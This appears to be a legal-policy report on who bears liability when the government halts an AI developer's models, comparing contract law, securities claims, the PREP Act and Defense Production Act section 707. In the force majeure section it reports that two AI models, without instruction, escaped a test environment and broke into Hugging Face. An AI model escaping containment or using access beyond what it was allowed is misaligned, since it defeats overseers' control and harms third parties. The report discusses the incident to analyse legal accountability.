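All of these businesses closed because of a virus, which was not the fault of either party to the contract, but a halt order may follow something the developer did. Under section 261, a party cannot rely on an event caused by its own fault, and the official commentary counts negligence as fault, as well as deliberate wrongdoing. Many force majeure clauses contain a similar limit.

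In *World of Boxing v. King* (2014), which Johnston discusses, a promoter had promised to produce a boxer for a fight. The boxer failed a drug test beforehand and was disqualified, so the fight could not take place. The court refused to excuse the promoter, because the boxer had failed tests before and the promoter should have written the contract to cover another failure.

An AI developer could be in the same position as the promoter. In July 2026, as Spencer Fane recounts, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had, without being told to, escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If the government had responded by halting OpenAI's models, its customers would have argued that a careful company would have contained them. OpenAI could have replied that the models got out through a software flaw nobody knew about. That reply is reasonable for a first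 escape, but it would be much less reasonable if escapes kept happening.

A contract may protect a developer where general law does not, because a clause that disclaims all liability for a legally required suspension may have no exception for fault. But New York courts will not enforce such clauses to excuse gross negligence, and California law does not let a firm escape liability for fraud or willful injury. Customers would therefore allege the worst conduct they plausibly could, and a judge might need evidence about what the developer's engineers knew before rejecting the allegation.

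### What investors could claim

No one commits securities fraud by obeying an order. A shareholder who lost money in a halt would attack something the company said earlier, usually under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. The shareholder must prove all of the following:

- The company made a false or misleading statement about something that would matter to a reasonable investor.
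- It did so knowingly or recklessly.
- The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of securities.
- The shareholder relied on it.
- The shareholder lost money, and the falsehood caused the loss.

The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes another statement misleading, so a company would not be liable merely for saying nothing about halts. Investors would have a stronger claim if the company described a present danger as hypothetical, for example by writing that the government "could" restrict its models when officials had already threatened to do so over a particular incident. The Ninth Circuit allowed similar claims to proceed against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, over data problems that the companies had allegedly known about when they described such problems as risks.

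Investors who bought shares in a public offering, or can trace their shares to one, have an easier claim under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They must show that the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, was materially false or misleading when it took effect, but they need not prove intent and usually need not prove reliance. The company can reduce the damages by showing that something other than the misstatement made the price fall. Anthropic's offering is only weeks old, so its lawyers would worry most about this claim if a halt came in 2027.

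Most of the $20 billion fall in the example developer's market value would result from the halt, which is not a wrong by the company against its shareholders. But if a court attributed even a tenth of the fall to concealment, $2 billion would be in dispute, ten times what the customers had prepaid. Only people who bought shares at the inflated price could recover any of it.

Shareholders could also sue the directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it, and any damages would go to the company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, this is called a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case. The plaintiffs must show that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or that they had a system and consciously ignored what they learned from it. The directors must have acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. The plaintiffs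 must usually also show that asking the board itself to sue would have been pointless.

Few of these suits succeed, but Delaware judges take them more seriously when the neglected risk is central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let one proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no process for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million. Plaintiffs could compare an AI company's board to these two if it never asked for reports on models escaping from tests. Obeying the halt order would not worsen the directors' position, since Delaware law forbids them to knowingly have the company break the law.

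A compliance shield would not block suits alleging that a prospectus was misleading or that a board failed in bad faith to supervise the company, because the alleged wrong in each case came before the order.

### The claims that survive

Even without a new statute, the business customers' claims for lost profits and switching costs would mostly fail. The customers would probably get their $200 million back, or equivalent service later, unless they had agreed to give that up. Other claims are more likely to succeed.

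The $300 million due under the take-or-pay contract is payment for reserved chips. If the government orders only the developer to stop, the provider still has chips ready and the developer can still pay. American judges in natural-gas cases in the 1980s generally held that a take-or-pay buyer promises either to take the gas or to pay for it, so trouble with taking it does not excuse payment. Frustration of purpose is unlikely to help the developer, because ninety days is a small part of a five-year contract and the developer could use the chips for an older model or for research that the order permits. A clause as broad as the Chicago restaurant's might reduce the bill, for example to $75 million if a quarter of the capacity remained useful. If the government instead orders the provider to stop, the developer would normally owe nothing for chips it could not use, unless the contract made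 payment unconditional.

*Loans.* A cloud provider that lost this income could default on its own debts, and lenders often write their contracts to rule out any excuse. In a case Johnston cites, a borrower blamed missed payments on a Chinese government policy that had delayed its income from a toll road. The court pointed to a clause under which an event counted as a default even if a government order had caused it.

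If customers proved that the developer's negligence caused the order, the developer would lose the general excuse, and the customers could claim lost profits on top of the refund. Standard terms would still limit most of them to a year's fees.

An order might restrict a model only partially, by banning one use or limiting how many people could use it at once. The developer would still have to perform the parts of its contracts that remained lawful, and any customer who received less than another could challenge how the developer had divided the remaining service.

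*Over-compliance.* United Airlines canceled flights early in the pandemic and offered passengers credit instead of refunds, citing travel warnings and stay-at-home orders. In *Rudolph v. United Airlines* (2021), also in Johnston's survey, a federal judge accepted the excuse for a flight to Costa Rica, which had closed its border. The judge wanted evidence on whether the orders or business reasons had caused the other cancellations. Users who lost access even though a halt order did not cover them would be in the same position as the passengers on those other flights. Phillips was excused for acting two days early only because a ban soon followed.

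*Customers further down the chain.* The hospital's $5 million claim is against a small software vendor that received no government order. In 1932, a New York court refused to excuse a molasses middleman when the refinery it relied on produced too little, though it said the refinery's destruction would have been different. By that logic, the vendor would be excused if it had promised software built on the halted model in particular, but probably not if it had promised only software that schedules operations and another model would have worked.

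*Contracts under foreign law.* American judges may excuse a firm that obeys a foreign government, since both section 264 and the Code mention foreign orders. Foreign judges need not excuse a firm that obeys an American order. Page cautiously wrote in *The Law Of Contracts*, an old American treatise, that an order discharges a contract "at least" in the courts of the government that issued it. This matters for Anthropic because its customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with an Irish subsidiary. If the U.S. government addressed its order to the American parent, the subsidiary would have to explain to a European court why it had stopped too.

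A developer with a complete excuse must still pay lawyers to prove it. JN sued Phillips in June 2020 and lost in the appeals court in March 2022. Even this relatively quick win, in which the judges needed no evidence beyond the complaint and the contracts, took Phillips 21 months. If 100 customers sued a halted developer and each case cost $1 million to defend, the developer would spend $100 million, half of what its customers had prepaid, even if it owed them no damages. An immunity that let judges dismiss such suits at the outset would save much of that money, but a statute that merely restated section 264 as a defense would save very little.

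## How the PREP Act protects firms, and whether its terms fit a halt

Congress gave firms immunity from lawsuits in the PREP Act so that they would make and distribute vaccines, drugs and tests in an emergency. The immunity covers losses that result from using a product, so its terms do not fit an AI halt, which causes losses by preventing people from using one. The Act still looks promising as a model for a halt statute in one respect, because a federal appeals court ruled in July 2026 that the immunity bars claims for breach of contract as well as claims over injuries.

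### What the immunity covers

The PREP Act's liability rules, in 42 U.S.C. § 247d-6d, take effect when the Secretary of Health and Human Services publishes a declaration. The Secretary must find that a disease or other health threat is an emergency, or that there is a credible risk it will become one, and must recommend making or using particular products against it. The declaration specifies the threat, dates, population and area it covers. The Secretary can amend it but cannot withdraw protection for doses people have already received.

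Courts may not review a PREP Act declaration. Under a similar rule for halt orders, Anthropic's protection in June 2026 would not have depended on whether the order was lawful. But the rule would also stop a developer or its customers from challenging a mistaken halt in court.

While a declaration is in force, a "covered person" is "immune from suit and liability" under federal and state law for losses related to the use of a covered countermeasure. Covered persons include the federal government, manufacturers, distributors, the officials who run a vaccination program and the health workers who give the doses. A manufacturer's suppliers, contractors and parent companies count as manufacturers, and distributors include carriers, warehouses and pharmacies. A halt statute with equally broad definitions would protect the cloud provider and resellers even if the government sent the order only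 to the developer.

The product must be a covered countermeasure. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* lists four types: products for use against a pandemic or epidemic, "security countermeasures" (for threats such as anthrax or radiation), products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized for emergency use, and approved respirators. Courts check whether a product qualifies. Bexis (2024), a defense lawyer who keeps a running list of rulings under the Act, describes a hand sanitizer case that a judge refused to end early because it was unclear whether the company had made and sold the product after the declaration.

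The Act defines loss as "any type of loss" and gives examples: death, injury, illness, fear of injury, and damage to property, "including business interruption loss". The loss must also have a causal relationship with somebody's use of the countermeasure, so losses from a halt may not qualify, even though the phrase "business interruption loss" seems to fit them. A factory would suffer the required kind of business interruption if it had to close for a day because its workers felt ill after their vaccinations. The causal relationship can run through the product's design, testing, manufacture, marketing or sale.

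The Act also overrides any state legal requirement for a countermeasure that conflicts with or differs from the Act's own requirements and concerns the product's design, sale, use or safety. States cannot avoid the immunity by suing on their own behalf either. In *Texas v. Pfizer* (2025), a court dismissed the state's suit over how Pfizer had promoted its COVID-19 vaccine, partly because the Act made the company immune. A similar override in a halt statute could stop a state from, for example, requiring 30 days' notice before a developer withdraws a model.

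When a product is withdrawn, the PREP Act requires each declaration to extend protection past its end date, long enough for manufacturers to take back their stock and for others to limit its use. This protects a firm if someone is harmed by a leftover dose during the withdrawal, but not if a clinic sues over money it lost because it had no more doses to give.

### The willful misconduct exception

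The immunity has a single exception. A person who suffers death or serious physical injury because of a covered person's willful misconduct can sue, or a representative can sue for them. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted in all three of these ways:

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification;
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk, so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

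Under the Act, this standard is stricter than negligence or recklessness, and the Secretary must write regulations that narrow it further. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". An injury is serious only if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage.

The procedure for suing is also demanding. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the case, and the victim must usually apply first to the Act's compensation fund, which has paid few claimants. The complaint must describe in detail each act of misconduct by each defendant. The plaintiff must swear to it and attach medical records and a statement from a doctor who did not treat the victim. The plaintiff cannot demand the company's documents until the court has rejected any motion to dismiss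 and, if the company appeals, the appeals court has ruled. A plaintiff who has to show what the company knew must therefore do so at first without its files.

Officials who run a program and health workers who give a countermeasure also cannot be guilty of willful misconduct if they acted in line with the Secretary's directions or recommendations. If they discover a relevant death or serious injury, this defense holds only if the health authorities were told within seven days. This is the closest the Act comes to protecting people for following government directions. An AI version could protect a developer that followed the halt order and promptly told the government about any serious harm from the shutdown, such as a hospital losing its software.

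Manufacturers and distributors cannot use that defense, but they have a stronger one. If federal health law or FDA law regulates their conduct, that conduct does not count as willful misconduct unless the government has brought an enforcement action over it and obtained a penalty or another remedy, such as a recall. So in practice the government decides whether most suits against a vaccine maker can proceed.

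This rule rewards cooperation. If the government orders a recall because a company refused to recall a product voluntarily, the order counts as enforcement and can allow a private suit, but a recall that the declaration itself calls for does not count as enforcement. A halt statute could make the same distinction, so that customers could not treat the order alone as proof of wrongdoing but could cite the developer's refusal to obey it.

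No plaintiff is known to have won under the exception. The most recent ruling concerns Taylor Sookra, who died in December 2021 at age 14, four months after receiving Pfizer's vaccine. The medical examiner attributed her death to heart failure from myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and also listed COVID-19 as a significant condition. Her parents sued in December 2023, and a single judge dismissed their claim against Pfizer because they had not applied to the fund. In *Sookra v. Pfizer Inc*, Millett (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that only a three-judge panel could make that decision, and sent the case back. By then, two and a half years after the parents sued, no court had considered whether Pfizer did anything wrong.

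Millett knew of only two other such suits. In one, a judge granted an unopposed motion to dismiss in 2021. In the other, *Watts v. DOD*, a dead man's estate accused the Defense Department, which had controlled the vaccine until he received it. A single judge dismissed that case in February 2026 and then withdrew the ruling so that three judges could decide. Three suits are too few to tell whether willful misconduct was rare or the procedure kept victims out of court, though the procedure would probably discourage most lawyers from taking even a good case.

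### Contract and patent claims

Most claims after a halt would be commercial, so it matters whether the Act bars commercial claims. Two recent cases point in different directions.

Brianne Dressen joined a trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in November 2020. The consent form included the company's promise to pay reasonable costs of treating injuries caused by the vaccine, and a warning that federal law might limit her right to sue. Dressen suffered debilitating injuries after the injection, and when the company rejected her request for care and compensation, she sued for breach of contract. In November 2024 Judge Robert Shelby, in Utah, let the case proceed. He reasoned that a vaccine cannot by itself cause a breach of contract, and that AstraZeneca had made a separate promise and broken it. Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug companies, called this the only ruling in the country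 to let any theory of liability proceed against a vaccine maker.

AstraZeneca's lawyer argued on appeal that Shelby had considered whether the vaccine caused the breach, when the Act's test is whether it caused the loss, Courthouse News reported. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Utah, agreed on July 23, 2026. Arnold & Porter (2026), which represented AstraZeneca, said no earlier decision had settled the scope of the immunity in such a case.

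Judge Hartz (2026), in *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*, relied mainly on the words "any type of loss", which are not limited to particular kinds of lawsuit. The Act's reference to business interruption would make little sense if the Act covered only injury suits, because businesses often claim for such losses under contracts, usually insurance policies. Less than two months before passing the PREP Act, Congress gave gun makers an immunity that expressly excluded some contract claims, but it put no such exclusion in the PREP Act.

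Hartz applied a "but-for" test of causation, under which the vaccine counts as a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. Dressen would have had no medical bills to claim without the injection, so the vaccine was a cause of her loss even though the broken promise was also a cause. The court did not decide whether the Act requires a closer connection, because Dressen had not argued that it does.

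Dressen also argued that wiping out her contract rights would be a taking of private property, for which the Constitution requires just compensation. The court disagreed, because Congress may override private contracts when it regulates, as long as it takes nothing for the government's own use. If other courts follow this reasoning, an immunity for halted developers would probably survive the same objection from their customers.

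The trial judge must still decide whether a company can waive the immunity and, if so, whether AstraZeneca did so by promising to pay. If an AI vendor could not waive a similar immunity, any promise of lower fees or other help during a halt could be worthless. A legislature could avoid this problem by stating that the immunity does not cancel what a firm has specifically promised to do in a halt.

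North Carolina's highest court read "loss" more narrowly in 2025, in a case about a 14-year-old boy who received a COVID-19 vaccine without his or his mother's consent. The Tenth Circuit found that decision unpersuasive.

The patent case involves two makers of flocked swabs, whose short fibers collect samples from the nose or throat. Copan sued Puritan for patent infringement in 2018. After the pandemic raised demand sharply, Puritan won an Air Force contract that it said paid for a new factory (*Copan Italia SpA v. Puritan Medical Products Company LLC*, Federal Circuit, 2024). Puritan then claimed PREP Act immunity for the swabs it made there. Crouch (2024) explains that lawyers have based such arguments on the words "business interruption loss", since a patent owner loses business to the infringer.

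The trial court refused to dismiss the claims. In May 2024 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, declined to intervene because the refusal had not conclusively settled anything, according to IP Update. In July 2025 Judge Stacey Neumann, in Maine, ruled against Puritan, writing that the immunity "is primarily concerned with shielding claims that arise from physical harm", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Covid Test Swabs Not Shielded from Patent Liability, Court Rules* (2025). Robertson expected an appeal in *US federal court closes door on PREP Act immunity for patent infringement* (2025), but the Federal Circuit is not known to have ruled on the question since.

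Neumann's emphasis on physical harm is hard to reconcile with the Tenth Circuit's reading of "any type of loss", but the two results are compatible. Dressen's claim began with an injury from a vaccine, while Copan's arose as soon as Puritan made the swabs and would have existed even if nobody had used one. No appeals court is known to have applied the immunity to a dispute between two businesses over money alone, and most suits after a halt would be of that kind.

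AstraZeneca needed more than 20 months to overturn the trial judge's decision, and Puritan spent nearly four years seeking an immunity it did not get. If the statute allowed this kind of argument, a halted developer would save much less on legal fees than the word "immunity" suggests.

### Proposals to repeal or narrow the Act

Some members of Congress want to abolish the immunity. Rep. Thomas Massie's *PREP Repeal Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would repeal both the immunity and the compensation fund. In February 2026, Sen. Rand Paul introduced the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to end the liability shield for vaccine makers. His office complains in *Dr. Rand Paul Introduces the End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026) that federal law gives these companies, including makers of COVID-19 vaccines, protection that other medical manufacturers lack. Public health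 experts warned that the bill could severely reduce vaccine production, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026).

A milder bill, co-led by Reps. Lloyd Smucker and Lloyd Doggett, would improve compensation by moving pending COVID-19 vaccine claims to the older program for routine vaccines, according to Smucker's office. That program is generally faster and gives claimants more procedural protection.

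None of these bills has become law. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* that the health department moved in mid-2026 to end the declarations that allowed emergency use of COVID-19 products, while PREP Act protection stayed in place. An AI developer relying on a similar shield would want to know what happens to old claims if a later Congress repeals it. The PREP Act bars the Secretary from removing protection retroactively, but Congress could still try to do so.

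### Losses from stopping a product

As written, the Act would not cover a halt even if an AI model counted as a countermeasure. Customers' losses would come from not using the model, and courts have generally refused to apply the immunity when a defendant failed to use a countermeasure. Bexis lists several such rulings, many about nursing homes that allegedly did too little to prevent infection.

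Courts have made an exception for scarce supplies. In *Maney v. Brown* (2024), prisoners in Oregon sued state officials for vaccinating other groups first. The Ninth Circuit held that the immunity covered decisions about who should get scarce doses, and the federal health department had taken a similar view in its COVID-19 declaration. The immunity might similarly protect a developer that had to ration a partly restricted model and served hospitals before advertisers. The same reasoning would be hard to extend to a ban on all use of the model, because nobody else receives what the customer was denied.

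A legislature could fix this by replacing the reference to using a product with one to suspending a model. If it kept the rest of the PREP Act's wording, developers and cloud providers would be immune from all claims for loss "relating to" the suspension. That immunity would be very broad, especially if courts applied the Tenth Circuit's but-for test.

In the 90-day example, the business customers' claim to their $200 million exists only because of the halt, so the developer might keep money that existing contract law would probably make it return. This worry is realistic. Shelby objected that AstraZeneca could even refuse to pay trial participants the $125 it had promised for each visit. The Tenth Circuit was willing to assume that the Act would bar a claim for that money, and did not think the result absurd.

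The developer could also argue that a shield with the PREP Act's terms covers the $300 million it owed its cloud provider, because without the halt it would have used its chips and paid. A judge might answer that an unpaid bill is not a "loss", but the Act covers "any type of loss", which makes that answer less secure. Investors could have trouble suing over a misleading prospectus, since the halt was one cause of the fall in the share price. The PREP Act bars federal claims too, and a Pennsylvania judge applied it in 2023 to a suit under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government. A shield limited to what a firm did in order to obey would not block the investors' claims or a suit over the unpaid bill.

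The willful misconduct exception would not help any of these claimants, because it covers only death and serious physical injury. If a patient died because the hospital's scheduling software stopped working, the family could at least try to use the exception, but the hospital could not use it to recover its $5 million, however badly the developer had behaved. The hospital also could not apply to a fund like the Act's, which pays only for serious injuries and deaths. These limits make some sense for vaccines, where the worst losses are physical, but after a halt they would exclude nearly everyone who had lost anything.

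### Volunteers and firms under orders

The PREP Act shields firms from liability so that they will be more willing to make products such as new vaccines quickly. An appeals court, in a passage Bexis quotes, said the purpose was to "encourage voluntary participation". But a halt order is compulsory, and the penalties for refusing already give a developer a powerful reason to obey. In this respect the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require firms to fill its orders first, is a closer precedent.

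Supporters of a shield can still appeal to speed and fairness, but the PREP Act's reasoning applies best when officials ask, rather than order, a developer to pause a model while they investigate a possible danger. The developer can refuse. If it agrees, its customers can sue, and it has no order to cite in its defense. A shield that covers only obedience to binding orders would give the developer a reason to wait for one.

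Vaccine makers also did not cause the pandemic, whereas a developer may have brought the halt on itself. Immunity could then protect developers that behaved badly. Congress had less reason to consider this problem when it wrote the PREP Act, because it was mainly worried about harm from a product that the government wanted people to use. The willful misconduct exception limits the problem only if it applies to those developers.

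### Four hypothetical firms

The table shows how four kinds of developer would probably fare if a legislature adopted the PREP Act's three-part definition of willful misconduct but let customers sue for financial losses.

| What the developer did | Wrongful purpose? | No justification? | Obvious risk, with harm highly likely to outweigh benefit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hid test results that led to the order | Yes, if it meant to deceive officials | Yes, if it had to disclose them | Only if the results were dire | Usually missed |
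| Delayed or faked compliance | Yes for faking, seldom for delay | Yes for faking, arguable for delay | Depends on the danger | Worst cases caught |
| Used the order to escape a losing contract | Doubtful | Yes, once the order ends | No | Missed |
| Shut down more than it had to | Rarely | Arguable | Rarely | Nearly always missed |

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model can help people attack power grids. It conceals the results and keeps selling access until the government finds out and halts the model. If the law required it to report the results, customers could probably show a wrongful purpose and a lack of justification. The risk requirement is harder to meet. If the tests suggested a 2% chance that somebody would use the model to cause a disaster, most people would call the risk intolerable, but harm with a 2% chance is not "highly probable". The customers could reply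 that a small chance of an enormous disaster outweighs the benefits on average, but the wording does not fit that argument well, and they would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence.

Customers would also have to show that the developer's concealment caused their losses. The developer could argue that if it had reported the results at once, the government would have halted the model sooner and the customers would have lost access anyway. That argument would not work against customers who prepaid after the developer knew about the results, because prompt reporting would have led to a halt before they paid.

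If the legislature also copied the protection for manufacturers, none of these customers could sue until the government had won its own case against the developer. The government might prefer not to bring one, because an agency that has just obtained commitments from a developer, as the Commerce Department did from Anthropic, has little reason to prosecute.

Telling the government that a training run has stopped while secretly continuing it is the clearest case of a wrongful purpose and a lack of justification. The order itself would help to prove that the developer knew about the danger, though a precautionary order might not show that harm was highly likely. A developer that spends two days arguing honestly about what the order covers would almost certainly not fall under the exception for willful misconduct. That is probably right, since penalties can deal with the delay.

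Customers often lose nothing when a developer complies late, because they keep their access for longer. But if the government discovers the deception and extends the halt from 90 days to 180, they lose another 90 days of access. The PREP Act's immunity does not depend on obedience, so a copy of it could protect the developer against claims over those extra days unless the customers proved all three elements. A compliance shield would not, because the developer did not obey the order.

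Suppose a developer has agreed to serve an insurance company for three years at a price that will lose it $40 million. It cancels the contract on the first day of a 90-day halt, and the insurer pays an extra $30 million to use another model. The order justifies stopping for 90 days but not canceling the remaining years. However, a court might not call saving money a wrongful purpose, and the developer's $40 million benefit exceeds the insurer's $30 million harm, so the exception would not apply to this developer.

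The causal link requirement might not rule this out either, because the developer could say that it would have kept performing without the halt, which satisfies a but-for test. Ordinary contract law would serve the insurer better, since a temporary ban normally excuses performance only while the ban lasts.

*The excessive shutdown.* The government halts one model, and the developer withdraws three because it is unsure how far the order reaches. It has no wrongful purpose, so the exception does not apply. The PREP Act has a separate rule for mistakes like this. An official or health worker who gives a vaccine to someone outside the declared population or area keeps the immunity if they could reasonably have believed the person qualified. Manufacturers and distributors keep theirs regardless of what they believed.

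In June 2026, a reasonable-belief rule would probably have protected Anthropic on the first night of its blanket shutdown, but perhaps not by the second week. A rule like the one for manufacturers would have protected the company for all 18 days.

In an extreme case, the willful misconduct exception could apply to a developer that shut down more than the order required. Suppose the developer knew that emergency rooms relied on a model the order did not mention, and withdrew the model anyway to free chips for its own research. If patients died as a result, their families might be able to prove all three elements of willful misconduct, and the PREP Act's original limit to death and serious injury would not bar their claims.

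## Laws that already protect firms for obeying an order

Several federal laws on defense production, sanctions, electricity, telephones and surveillance protect firms from liability for complying with government orders. They are closer models for a halt statute than the PREP Act because they protect obedience itself. The broadest protection is section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which a federal appeals court has applied to a customer's suit against a supplier that put government work first. The Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, appears to contain no such protection.

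### Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make a firm fill defense orders before its other orders. The firm's other customers then have to wait, and they may sue. Under the current text of section 707 (50 U.S.C. § 4557), nobody owes damages or penalties for anything they did or failed to do as a direct or indirect result of obeying a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later declares it invalid.

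Congress broadened the wording. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, filed in a 1996 Supreme Court case, traces it to the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which covered only "damages or penalties for any default under any contract or order". Congress dropped the reference to contracts in 1950, and the committee reports do not explain why. In 1952 it deleted the word "his" before "compliance", so that a firm could also claim protection based on someone else's compliance. The Senate report gave the example of a contractor who cannot finish a job because the government has forbidden a supplier to ship the parts.

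The 1952 change matters for AI because many firms sell products that run on someone else's model. If a halt statute used the same wording, a cloud company that resells the model and the small vendor whose scheduling software failed at the hospital could both use the shield, even if only the developer had received an order. The hospital would then have nobody to sue for its $5 million.

Section 707 would not bar some of the other claims. It covers "damages or penalties", and a refund is ordinarily neither, so the business customers could probably still recover the $200 million they had prepaid. If the order went only to the developer, the cloud provider could probably still collect its $300 million, though the developer's lawyers would point out that the section also covers indirect results of compliance.

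Section 707 is written as a defense, and its wording does not require a judge to dismiss a case early. Regulators have reused the text almost word for word in *Defense against claims for damages*, a provision of the Code of Federal Regulations that covers priority orders for energy supplies.

The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress extends it. It was due to expire on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not extend it until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, Congress moved the date to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A draft stopgap bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) extended the Act again and continued other programs to December 11, 2026. The stopgap became law in September and funds federal agencies until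 the same day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act's main powers therefore probably expire on December 11 unless Congress acts again. The administration was still using them in October, when it announced money for a gas pipeline and power lines, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). A House committee approved a bill to renew and revise the Act by 41 votes to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

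Section 707 never expires, because Congress exempted it from the deadline. A firm that obeyed an order in 2026 can therefore still use the defense if a customer sues in 2029. But the section protects firms only when they obey orders under the Defense Production Act, so it would not cover orders under a new halt statute unless Congress extended it to them. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities under the Act, and a government lawyer might argue that this includes taking chips away from a training run. No court is known to have considered that argument.

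### Late aircraft and informal requests

Between 1965 and 1968, Eastern Air Lines signed contracts for 99 jets, worth about half a billion dollars, with Douglas Aircraft, which became McDonnell Douglas in 1967. Ninety of the jets arrived late, by an average of 80 days. The manufacturer blamed the Vietnam War. The military had asked aircraft makers and their suppliers to put its work first. It mostly did so without issuing formal orders, a practice known as jawboning. In July 1966, the director of the President's emergency planning office approved the arrangement in a letter that circulated through the industry. Officials told firms that those that resisted an informal request would receive a formal directive.

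Eastern sued in 1970. The trial judge ruled that only formal written orders could excuse a delay, and did not let the jury hear evidence of the informal pressure. The jury found that none of the 7,426 days of delay was excusable and awarded $22.2 million in damages. The judge added interest, which brought the judgment to $24.55 million.

In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), the Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. Judge Ainsworth held that section 707 covered delays caused by the government's informal requests. The Act does not define "order", and courts in both world wars had treated a polite request as an order when the government had the power to compel compliance. Witnesses had also told Congress in 1950 that officials would try voluntary methods first and use compulsion only if those failed. Ainsworth reasoned that if only formal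 orders counted, suppliers would demand the right paperwork before acting, causing delays the military could not accept.

The manufacturer also won on its contract, which had an "excusable delay" clause that mentioned government priorities. The court held that an event named in such a clause excuses a delay even if both sides could have foreseen it. The trial judge had also erred by not letting the jury decide whether Eastern had told the manufacturer in time that it considered the delays a breach.

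The ruling helps a developer that pauses a model at an official's request. Under a shield worded like section 707, the developer could argue that the request was in substance an order. That argument depends on the official having the power to compel the pause. If no halt statute exists, or the statute doesn't cover the model, the pause was voluntary.

Ainsworth also relied on a 1917 Supreme Court decision that excused the owners of a German ship that turned back to port shortly before World War I broke out. A developer that stops a training run because it expects a halt order the next day could cite the same decision. Its customers would answer that the ship's owners were right about the war, so the decision doesn't protect a developer if the order never comes.

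However, the manufacturer was excused only for delays that the government's policy had caused, and Eastern said that bad management had caused them. A new jury would have to divide the 7,426 days of delay between the two causes. The first trial had lasted four and a half months, and the reversal came six years after Eastern sued. A halted developer whose service was unreliable before the order could face a similar inquiry.

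How much section 707 adds to ordinary contract law is also debatable. In an earlier case, the Fifth Circuit said that, apart from protecting firms that obey invalid orders, the section merely declares the common-law excuse of impossibility. If that is right, its main benefit is certainty, because a firm can rely on one federal rule instead of guessing how a court in each state will treat an informal request or an unlawful order.

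### Who pays if the shield fails

From 1964 to 1968 the military bought the herbicide Agent Orange for use in Vietnam. The government used the Defense Production Act to require one supplier, the Wm. T. Thompson Company, to make it, with civil and criminal fines if the company refused. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on the herbicide. The companies settled in 1984, hours before trial, for $180 million. Thompson paid $3.1 million of that and Hercules, another supplier, paid $18.8 million. The two had also spent more than $9 million on their defense.

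Both companies asked the government to pay them back. Thompson argued that by compelling production and enacting section 707, the government had implicitly promised to cover the company's losses. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), by six votes to two. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the section "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". Federal officials generally cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated, and when Congress has wanted to reimburse contractors, as for some nuclear accidents, it has passed detailed statutes. Justice Breyer dissented because he thought the companies should have a chance to prove an implied promise, since the government had forced them into the contracts and, they alleged, knew more about the dangers than they did.

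A legislature that wants the government to reimburse halted firms therefore has to say so and provide the money. Otherwise, a developer that loses a case despite its legal protection, or settles to avoid that risk, pays the bill itself. Thompson was not reimbursed, even though the government had given it no choice about making the product.

The justices did not decide which claims section 707 blocks. The Justice Department had urged them to limit it to suits by customers whose orders the government had displaced, and lower courts had mostly moved in that direction. The department pointed out that the judge in the veterans' litigation had refused to apply the section to the veterans' injuries, and that another court had refused to let Hercules use it against liability under federal environmental law. These rulings distinguish protection for obeying a government order from immunity for harm,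 much as a halt statute would need to.

A halted developer would lose little protection under the Justice Department's narrow reading of section 707. The developer would most want protection against claims by customers who did not get what they had ordered, and the section covers those claims on any reading.

### Sanctions and the missing export shield

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the President has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Act allows the government to freeze foreign-owned property and forbid transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The provision that protects those who comply, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(3), has two parts.

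Under the first part, obeying a sanctions rule or direction is "a full acquittance and discharge for all purposes" of the firm's obligation, to the extent that it obeyed. If the government tells a bank to put a customer's $1 million into a blocked account, for example, the customer cannot sue the bank for failing to hand over the money. Under the second part, no court may hold anyone liable for acting, or failing to act, in good faith and in reliance on the Act or on a rule or direction under it.

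The good-faith rule is more forgiving than section 707. If a bank freezes the account of an innocent customer whose name closely resembles a sanctioned person's, its mistake arguably did not result from "compliance", because no rule required the freeze. But the bank may still have acted in good faith and in reliance on the rules. The Ohio accounting firm in the earlier example, which lost access to Fable 5 although the June order did not cover its staff, would struggle to overcome this kind of protection. It would have to argue that Anthropic's reliance on the order had stopped being honest, not just that a more careful company would have restored the firm's access sooner.

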